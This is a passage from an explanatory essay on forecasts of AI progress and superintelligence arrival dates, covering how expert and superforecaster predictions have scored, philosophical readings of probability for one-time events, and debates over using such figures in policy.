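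Some of the drift toward later dates in 2025 can be explained without bad news about AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, as long as AGI has not arrived, there is always an even chance that it will arrive within the next ten years. Each year without AGI moves her median date a year later, even though her view of the technology hasn't changed. FutureSearch notes that a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, but strictly this applies to her probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year, not to her median date.

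Moving a forecast to an earlier date requires new evidence, and in 2026 the forecasters largely relied on the same evidence. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland cited a faster METR trend, the success of coding agents and the confidence of researchers at AI companies. Many of the others on FutureSearch's list watch the same charts and read each other's work, so their agreement should count as far fewer than thirteen separate judgments. The November report had the same effect on a larger scale. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying it moved his median for an automated AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

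## How past AI forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of superintelligence by 2060, but the people who make such forecasts also predict nearer events, and many of those predictions can now be checked. Since 2021 experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, coding and tests of knowledge. In some older predictions about games and physical tasks, they overestimated how fast it would improve.

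### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who said 80 percent gets one of two scores:

the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower is better, and organizers average the scores over many questions. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives tournament scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. (Some tournaments add the errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so comparisons only work within one system.)

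A 50 percent forecast for 2060 will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not superintelligence has arrived by then, so the outcome won't show whether the forecast was good. Earlier points on the same curve can be checked sooner but reveal little. On the 2023 ESPAI curve, the chance of HLMI by 2027 was 10 percent. If HLMI doesn't arrive by then, that forecast will score 0.01, and a forecast of 1 percent would score 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, although the forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

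Experts' forecasting can be tested for now only on nearer-term questions about things other than superintelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* suggested testing its own respondents this way, since they had predicted many milestones for the following decade. It also mentioned a long-running study in which political experts forecast worse than crude statistical extrapolations. It offered some hope that AI experts would do better, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular.

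### Always about 20 years away

The early record is poor. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, some computer scientists chose "20 years" as the time until machines reached adult-level intelligence, but this had not happened by 1992.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions, made since the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Many readers took this as a sign that forecasters choose a time frame short enough to be interesting but long enough that nobody will hold them to it.

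Finding a third of the predictions 15 to 25 years ahead is weaker evidence that people are drawn to that range than it seems. If people's answers center on 20 years and two thirds of them lie between 11 and 36 years, with a long tail towards late dates, about a third will fall between 15 and 25 years even if nobody favors that range. The people in the collection had also chosen to publish a date, and someone who expects AI in 200 years has less reason to write about it.

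Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. Their review still shows that published predictions contradicted each other and that many had already failed, but not that expertise is useless.

A better test of the pull is whether the predicted date stays the same number of years away as time passes. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so it got closer. The evidence on smaller milestones is less favorable to the forecasters.

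### Milestones from the researcher surveys

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Alexander graded the forecasts for the 32 narrower milestones in ESPAI by comparing the median dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys with what AI could do by then. The last two outcomes in this table update his list to late 2026.

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
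| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 at the latest |
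| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Mostly by late 2026 |

The 2016 forecasts looked very accurate in 2023. Alexander counted six milestones that had come early and six that were late, and only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the experts' 90 percent range. (His table shows at least seven late ones, but two of those missed by only a year.) The 2022 forecasts looked very poor, because nine milestones had already come early, none was late, and the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon.

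The count of nine to none is a little unfair, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. But the size of the errors is hard to excuse. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones the experts had placed four to ten years away. The experts also gave 2027 as the date when AI would win at poker, which a program had already done in 2019.

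Alexander suspects that researchers judge roughly how far off a task feels rather than predicting a date, so they say "about six years" for anything that sounds fairly hard, whenever they are asked. For something that happened in 2022, that answer looks prescient if given in 2016 and foolish if given again in 2022. If respondents had repeated their earlier answers, their dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, but the median shift was three years.

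Later data support his suspicion. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in later rounds, and found that the expected dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. Over the same period, the expected date for HLMI moved earlier. Researchers who followed the field closely and updated consistently should rarely come to expect the steps towards HLMI later but HLMI itself sooner.

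Events since 2023 have also spoiled the 2016 respondents' good record. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026. On any reasonable reading, such systems have passed the Putnam milestone, about 25 years earlier than the 2016 forecast. It is less clear whether AI has met the milestone for publishable theorems, which also requires it to think up the theorems routinely and without help. If it has, the 2016 median was 40 years too late.

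The forecasts for the software tasks added in the 2023 survey look much better. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance by 2028 of building a payment website from scratch and of fine-tuning a language model from a one-sentence instruction. AI systems now often finish software work that would take a person a day, so both tasks are well within their reach.

### Who decides that a machine can fold laundry

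Alexander used three judges. Grace and colleagues keep all the old tasks in each new survey, so they don't have to decide which ones AI can already do.

The survey's full wording specifies a machine that folds laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Alexander shortens this to folding as well as the best humans, which leaves out speed and raises the standard of skill, so a robot could pass either test and fail the other. The survey also counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. A judge therefore has to estimate what a laboratory could build, rather than wait for a robot to appear in a shop.

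Alexander classified two AI milestones differently within a single article. In his table for the 2016 survey, AI had already learned to transcribe accented speech as well as a person and to recreate a scene on video from a new angle, but in his table for 2022 it had done neither. Without those two, the number of milestones from the 2016 survey that arrived early falls from six to four.

The 2016 forecasts for laundry and Angry Birds were too early. AI had still not reached either milestone in June 2023, after the forecast dates had passed, so any later progress in robots and game-playing programs doesn't change that result.

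### What 421 people expected of 2025

Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, leave less room for argument about whether they were right. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best AI scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the 421 responses. Most respondents found the survey through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

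| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 71.7 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
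| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4 percent | 2 percent | About 0.6 percent |

The first three values include OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced while the survey was open. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards. The close match between 40 and 40.7 is therefore partly luck, because these opposite errors canceled out.

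Some forecasters underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test. The error on revenue was larger. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, since the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but Epoch AI shows that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual figure.

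Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, an average of 81 percent of the ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration, but for revenue only 58 percent did. However, a hundred people's ranges for one benchmark are a single test of the group, because one surprising model can make most of them wrong together.

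The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to judge skill, but the contrast with the benchmark forecasts fits Epoch AI's conclusion that people predicted test scores better than real-world effects.

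### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

The AI Digest respondents followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their general forecasting skill, have done worse at predicting benchmark results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. On tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems, AI progressed at a pace that superforecasters and AI experts had considered very unlikely. In the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The Metaculus community and Steinhardt did best.

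The same bias appeared in XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. These are the probabilities that participants had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
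| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

The superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in green technology, so they don't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to take at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide out of the air as the machines actually did.

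Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness on AI did not extend to the full set. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individually they did not beat two trivial methods, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers greatly improved accuracy, but the combined forecast still did no better than extending the trend. This supports the forecasters who start from measured trends, at least for questions two or three years away.

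The newer LEAP panel has made the same kind of error. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey from late 2025, reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected AI to solve 14 percent of the problems in 2026 and 33 percent in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

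That result is less precise than it looks because the set contained only 15 problems, as a commenter under the summary pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them. With so few problems, two lucky solutions can add 13 percentage points. "Four years early" therefore overstates the evidence, but the experts were still too cautious, since the best score counts and GPT-5.2 solved five problems, whereas 14 percent is about two.

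### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. In 2025 LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of them. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 60 percent by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent and another quarter gave at most 30 percent.

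In 2026, AI helped solve two of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* recounts how OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. After 88 hours the agents had proved that the equations allow part of a fluid to become infinitely fast, and OpenAI announced the result on September 8. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after several independent checking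 programs had accepted it.

The median expert did reasonably well on the 2040 question. A forecast of 60 percent for something that happened has a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of 81 percent and 0.49 for one of 30 percent. But that score doesn't reflect that the event happened fourteen years before the deadline. The forecast for 2030 is more revealing. Bazir, writing for a small AI news site, gives it as 20 percent, which scores 0.64.

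ESPAI respondents were further off. In 2023 they expected HLMI in 2047 and the solution of such a long-standing problem even later. The two forecasts can be reconciled, because HLMI only has to beat human workers, who had solved just one of the seven problems. But together they mean that respondents expected machines to take over surveying, plumbing and every other job before solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

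Whether this forecast has come true also depends on how it was worded. LEAP's wording plainly covers both proofs. ESPAI's wording requires a solution "without more input from humans", but Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge spent about six weeks steering Claude. The Navier-Stokes agents come closer to the ESPAI standard, although they built on a method devised by two Spanish mathematicians. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), where 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication, and for general acceptance among mathematicians, before it considers paying. The same achievement can therefore be dated to 2026 under one set of criteria and to 2028 or later under another.

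### What the record means for 2060

Since 2021, superforecasters, AI experts and LEAP panelists have all tended to underestimate how quickly AI's measured abilities would improve. The largest errors were in mathematics, where people had thought AI would need decades. If a similar panel now forecasts 2057, these errors are a reason to suspect that the true date is earlier.

The XPT results allow a rough estimate of how strong that reason is. The experts expected advanced AI in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. The same improvement in language models produced all four AI results in the table above, so they can be treated as one result. The experts gave these results an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent, which favors the experts by 2.5 to 1. A listener who had trusted the two groups equally would then raise their trust in the experts' general outlook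 from 50 percent to about 72 percent. If the four results were independent, their probabilities could be multiplied, and the ratio would be about 65 to 1, enough for the same listener to side almost entirely with the experts.

Good benchmark forecasts support a forecaster's date for advanced AI only if the same outlook produced both, and the AI Digest survey gives reason to doubt that. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that chance could easily explain. The AI Futures Project remarks that because the whole group was about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030, AI would "naively" be on track for HLMI in 2030. The qualifier is warranted, because if people with different dates predict next year's scores equally well, those scores cannot show whose date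 is right.

Forecasters who agree about future benchmark scores can still disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that HLMI is several decades away without expecting test scores to stall. On this view, a system can do very well on tidy problems with clear answers and still be unable to run a messy project for a year. The fast growth in AI revenue is some evidence against his view, since customers pay for useful work rather than test scores.

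However, the survey cannot show whether 2060 in particular is too late, because 90 percent of its respondents expected HLMI by 2040. Its "long" timelines are mostly dates in the 2030s. A fair test would put the same forecasting questions to many more people who expect HLMI around 2060.

Another reason to take late dates seriously is that the date of HLMI depends on the last task machines master. The milestones that came late were folding laundry and several kinds of games, while those that came decades early were in mathematics. Experts who were far too pessimistic about theorems were not necessarily too pessimistic about surgery or house wiring. This argument is weaker for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which doesn't require physical work, and for AGI as LEAP defines it. The abilities that experts have underestimated make up much more of what those milestones require.

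Alexander warns against using a poor record as an excuse to move a forecast in the direction one already favored. In 2023 he thought that anyone who adjusted the experts' forecasts on the spot would do worse than the experts, and that the best available range for AI able to do anything humans can was 10 to 40 years, or 2033 to 2063. His warning was more persuasive then, when the 2016 forecasts had missed about equally in both directions. Since then, forecasts for cognitive tasks have been too late much more often than too early, and this evidence supports a modest shift towards earlier dates for those tasks. The record doesn't show exactly how large the shift should be.

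So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions has not shown whose long-run views to trust. In XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's scores on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1 percent and AI experts at 9 percent. If he affirms it, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

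## What a probability about a one-time event can mean

Superintelligence will either exist by the end of 2060 or it won't, and neither outcome would prove a forecast of 50 percent right or wrong. The forecast must therefore mean something other than what will happen, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

### Frequencies

The most familiar reading treats a probability as a frequency. A coin has a 50 percent chance of heads because about half of a long series of tosses come up heads. This reading works badly for events that happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin tossed once, whose frequency of heads is either 0 or 100 percent, whatever its bias. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this and held that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning, even if we know that person's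 health in detail. By his standard, a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2060 has no meaning either.

An analyst can try to apply the frequency reading to a one-time event by placing it in a group of similar events, called a reference class. Every event belongs to many such classes. The philosopher Alan Hájek, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, notes that in estimating his chance of living to 80 he could count himself among men, non-smokers, or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the frequency presumably differs for each. Superintelligence could count as an ambitious research goal, a technology that experts expected within 40 years, or the next in a series of AI milestones. The frequency reading provides no rule for choosing the right class, and the choice can change the estimate a great deal. Davidson's method gave anything from 4 to 38 percent for AGI by 2060,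 depending on the success rate he assumed.

Frequencies are more useful for judging forecasters. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about half of the events to which she gives a 50 percent probability will happen. But calibration describes her forecasting overall, and her forecast for 2060 is only one case in that record.

### Degrees of belief

Survey answers make more sense as degrees of belief. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti after him, proposed measuring a person's confidence by the bets she would accept. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if superintelligence exists by 2060 and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent would consider 50 cents a fair price, meaning she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for that amount.

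Her prices have to be consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns 51 percent to a statement and 51 percent to its opposite. Such a person would pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if superintelligence arrives by 2060, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The tickets cost her $1.02 and exactly one of them will pay, so she loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

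Forecasts for different years can be inconsistent in the same way. Someone who gives a 45 percent chance of superintelligent AI by 2050 but only 40 percent by 2060 would buy the 2050 ticket for 45 cents and sell the 2060 ticket for 40, losing at least five cents whatever happens.

A person is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, if, and only if, her betting prices break the rules of probability. The longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject points out that she could also protect herself by refusing to bet, so the argument is better understood as a test of consistency than as financial advice. The test is very easy to pass, since a person who gives superintelligence by 2060 a 1 percent chance and a person who gives it 99 percent can both be consistent.

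Real bets would be a poor measure of what people believe about the arrival of superintelligence, because it might make money worthless or kill the winner. An extreme case is the bet a man in Britain placed during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. It is safer to ask people what price they consider fair for a bet than to observe which bets they buy.

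### A range instead of a number

Many people have no single fair price. They might buy the ticket at 30 cents, sell it at 70, and do neither in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes how to represent such a person with a set of probabilities instead of one, and compares the set to a committee in her head whose members each have a definite opinion. In one of the entry's examples, it is hard to say why anyone's probability that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Readers could question a forecast of 2047 rather than 2048 in the same way.

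A range can also show how much evidence lies behind a belief. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased, has never been tossed. A forecaster who must give one number will say 50 percent for both. If she can give ranges, she can still say 50 percent for the first coin and "anywhere from 0 to 100 percent" for the second.

Groups have a similar problem. By Murphy and colleagues' measure, about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. An average curve merges the two. If each expert's curve is shown separately, its width shows that person's uncertainty, and the distance between curves shows the disagreement. An average would describe neither the view of the LEAP expert who wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI" nor that of another who called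 the rapid-progress scenario "unhinged".

One problem with ranges is that evidence can't narrow one that runs from 0 to 100 percent. Someone who starts with that range has to rule out some probabilities before she can learn from evidence. Suppose she sees evidence that is ten times as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2060 as if it isn't. The 10 percent in her range should rise to 53 percent, and the 90 percent to 99, but 0 and 100 don't change, so the range stays as wide as before.

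The philosopher Adam Elga raised another difficulty, and his example can be adapted to superintelligence. One investment gains $15 if superintelligence arrives by 2060 and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second investment does the reverse. A person with a very wide range of probabilities has no clear reason to accept either, yet accepting both guarantees her $5. Other philosophers have found a decision rule that forbids turning down both, as Elga has acknowledged. But critics say the rule gives odd advice in other cases.

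### When 50 percent means "no idea"

People who know nothing about a question can still arrive at 50 percent by using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor one over another. Superintelligence either arrives by 2060 or does not, so each outcome gets 50 percent. But the same reasoning gives 50 percent for arrival by 2050 and 50 percent for arrival by 2100, which leaves no chance of arrival between those years.

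The principle fails because there are many ways to divide the possibilities. A standard example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than six inches. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do.

AI forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose superintelligence needs between 1 and 1,000 times the computing power of today's largest projects, and the available computing power grows tenfold every decade. The chance of arrival within 15 years is 50 percent if arrival is equally likely in each of the next 30 years, but only 3 percent if every amount of computing power in that range is equally likely to be the amount needed. The second figure is lower because the available computing power will have grown only 32-fold by then.

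Survey researchers can detect some of the respondents who say 50 percent to mean "no idea" by asking about several years, because those respondents will tend to give the same answer for every year. The median answers to ESPAI's fixed-years question on HLMI rose with each later date, so the typical respondent was probably not answering this way. In the fixed-probabilities form, a respondent with no idea has to pick a number of years that feels about right, and such a guess is much harder to spot.

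How far new evidence moves a forecast is another sign of how much evidence was already behind it. Philosophers who defend single numbers say the two coins differ in this way. Under Laplace's rule of succession, one head should raise the probability of heads from 50 to 67 percent for the untossed coin, but only to 50.5 percent for the coin already tossed a hundred times. AI forecasts have behaved more like the first coin. The ESPAI date for HLMI moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and Lifland's median for an automated researcher moved by about three years after one METR report. A large move can also mean that the new evidence was strong, as METR's arguably was. Still, a date that shifts this easily can't have had much evidence behind it.

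### Whose belief is worth adopting

A person can adopt someone else's probability as their own. If a weather forecaster says there is a 10 percent chance of rain, most people believe it. They have good reason to, because the forecaster has made thousands of similar forecasts and anyone can check how often it rained afterward. People who forecast AI have a track record only on questions that resolved within a few years.

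People can also have reason to trust a forecast if it comes from a model whose parts others can check. Some of the models used to forecast AI timelines partly meet this standard. Other researchers can check how fast METR's time horizon doubles, but there is not yet a way to measure how long a horizon superintelligence requires.

Agreement among experts is good evidence if they reached their views independently. Otherwise they may all be making the same mistake. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the forecasts of LEAP's 339 experts removes about as much error as averaging two independent forecasts. The three surveys that put human-level AI around 2060 all drew on authors from the same two conferences.

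The popular claim about superintelligence by 2060 therefore has none of these supports. Urban got the date by adding a guess to a survey result. LEAP's date for AGI, 2057 or 2058, has more support, since its panelists explain their reasons and are building a forecasting record. But that record covers only the next few years, and panelists who follow the same news don't make independent forecasts.

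### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known case against using such figures in government. Writing about human extinction, they argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number alone doesn't provide one. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. A forecaster could support a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts, but they think all three fail for extinction by AI.

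The objection about past cases also applies to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that animal extinctions, industrial accidents and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI. That seems too strong for arrival dates, because researchers reach smaller AI milestones every year and forecasters can study how they came about. But all of those milestones fall short of superintelligence, and forecasters disagree about how much they reveal about it.

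Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids, for which theory supports risk estimates. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an asteroid's size to how often one strikes and how much damage it does, so they can estimate the risk from an impact larger than any on record. AI has no such theory. Narayanan and Kapoor single out the assumption that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. This criticism concerns estimates of when AGI will arrive, and it applies directly to work like Cotra's. Measured trends are a better basis, but the blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why they may not be enough. A trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology rather than the future systems that people fear. A trend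 in task lengths has the same weakness as a guide to superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring is their most original, but it mostly doesn't apply to estimates about 2060. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, yet they calculate that detecting the error would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with the Brier score. Errors in the middle of the scale are far easier to detect. If events have a 40 percent chance of happening, then after about 260 independent questions, a forecaster who says 40 percent has a 95 percent chance of a better Brier score than one who says 50. The difficulty with estimates about 2060 is that nobody can collect 260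 answers to questions that take 34 years to resolve.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to false precision. They complain that experts' vague fears are turned into exact numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. In XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Published dates for human-level AI vary less widely, but they still differ by decades, and headlines that give a single year hide this.

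Narayanan and Kapoor are more favorable to forecasts of milestones, as long as the outcome is clear. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave human-machine "intelligence parity" a 96 percent chance by 2040, but the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought the answer had little bearing on policy. They add that if they believed the forecast applied to intelligence parity in the full sense, they would want a safe transition to AGI to be a global priority. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only add up researchers' answers. Narayanan is also a co-author of the LEAP report, which analyzes 1.7 million words of participants' reasoning.

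A reader commented under the essay that a government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen with it and without it. This is also a problem for forecasts of dates, because most people who forecast arrival by 2060 don't say whether they allow for governments stopping the research. Two people could both say 50 percent, one because she thinks the technology is hard and the other because she expects a ban, though only the second thinks that policy makes much difference.

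### Why refusing a number doesn't avoid one

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and object only to how governments use them. Hickman (2024), who works at the forecast publisher Metaculus, defends that use in a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who is repeatedly right about AI progress, and that they work well alongside scenario planning.

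Decisions about superintelligence imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $50 billion if superintelligence arrived within ten years, and would otherwise be wasted. If the government declines because of the cost, it is acting as if the chance were below 2 percent. When officials don't state the probability they are relying on, nobody can challenge it.

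Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This rule would reject the $1 billion preparation however likely superintelligence was, so following it amounts to treating the chance as close to zero. They can answer that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others, which is reasonable for bans on open models but much less so for spending on preparation. Aryeh Englander, commenting under their essay, argues that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would increase the risk. He adds that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

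The reply doesn't justify exact figures, however. The government only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 2 percent, and a range is often enough for that. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of the experts gave full automation by 2048 a chance between 1 and 60 percent. All of these estimates justify a measure that is worthwhile at a chance of half a percent, and none justify one that needs 70 percent. It matters which expert is right only for measures with thresholds in between.

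### The next ten years

Preparations like these depend on the chance of an early arrival, which the 50 percent date doesn't reveal. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion now and saves $10 billion if superintelligence arrives by the end of 2036. If it arrives later, there will be time to take the measure then. Paying now is worthwhile if the chance of arrival by 2036 is above 10 percent. Three invented forecasters would decide as follows:

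| Forecaster | Chance by 2036 | 50 percent date | Pay now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 percent | 2060 | No |
| Ben | 25 percent | 2060 | Yes |
| Chloe | 15 percent | 2080 | Yes |

Ana and Ben have the same 50 percent date but make opposite choices. Chloe prepares and Ana doesn't, even though Chloe expects superintelligence twenty years later than Ana does.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the late 2050s, but their answers also imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039. If new evidence moved their 50 percent date to 2070 and left that 20 percent unchanged, the case for preparing early would be just as strong. After reviewing expert forecasts, 80,000 Hours concludes that none is reliable enough to rule AGI in or out in the near future. If a measure is worth taking at a 10 percent chance of AGI, being unable to rule AGI out may be reason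 enough to take it.

The 50 percent date matters more for choices that take decades to pay off, such as building a power station or saving for a pension. Someone who plans to retire in 2060 has much more reason to care whether that date is 2045 or 2075 than a minister deciding on next year's budget for AI safety.

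## The argument that AI matters more than climate change

Forecasts of superintelligence also figure in a debate about priorities. A common argument holds that AI is a more important problem than climate change:

1. Superintelligence is likely to arrive within decades.
2. It could end civilization or damage it permanently.
3. Climate change is very unlikely to do either.
4. The problem with the larger expected loss, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, deserves priority.

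A date such as 2060 supports only the first premise. The conclusion depends far more on the second, which needs its own evidence.

### Who has made the argument

Toby Ord supplied the best-known numbers in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with human values, and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through permanent collapse or tyranny. In arguing that AI is a risk, the book cites the 2016 survey's estimate of an even chance of HLMI by 2061. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about 11 times the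 risk from climate change.

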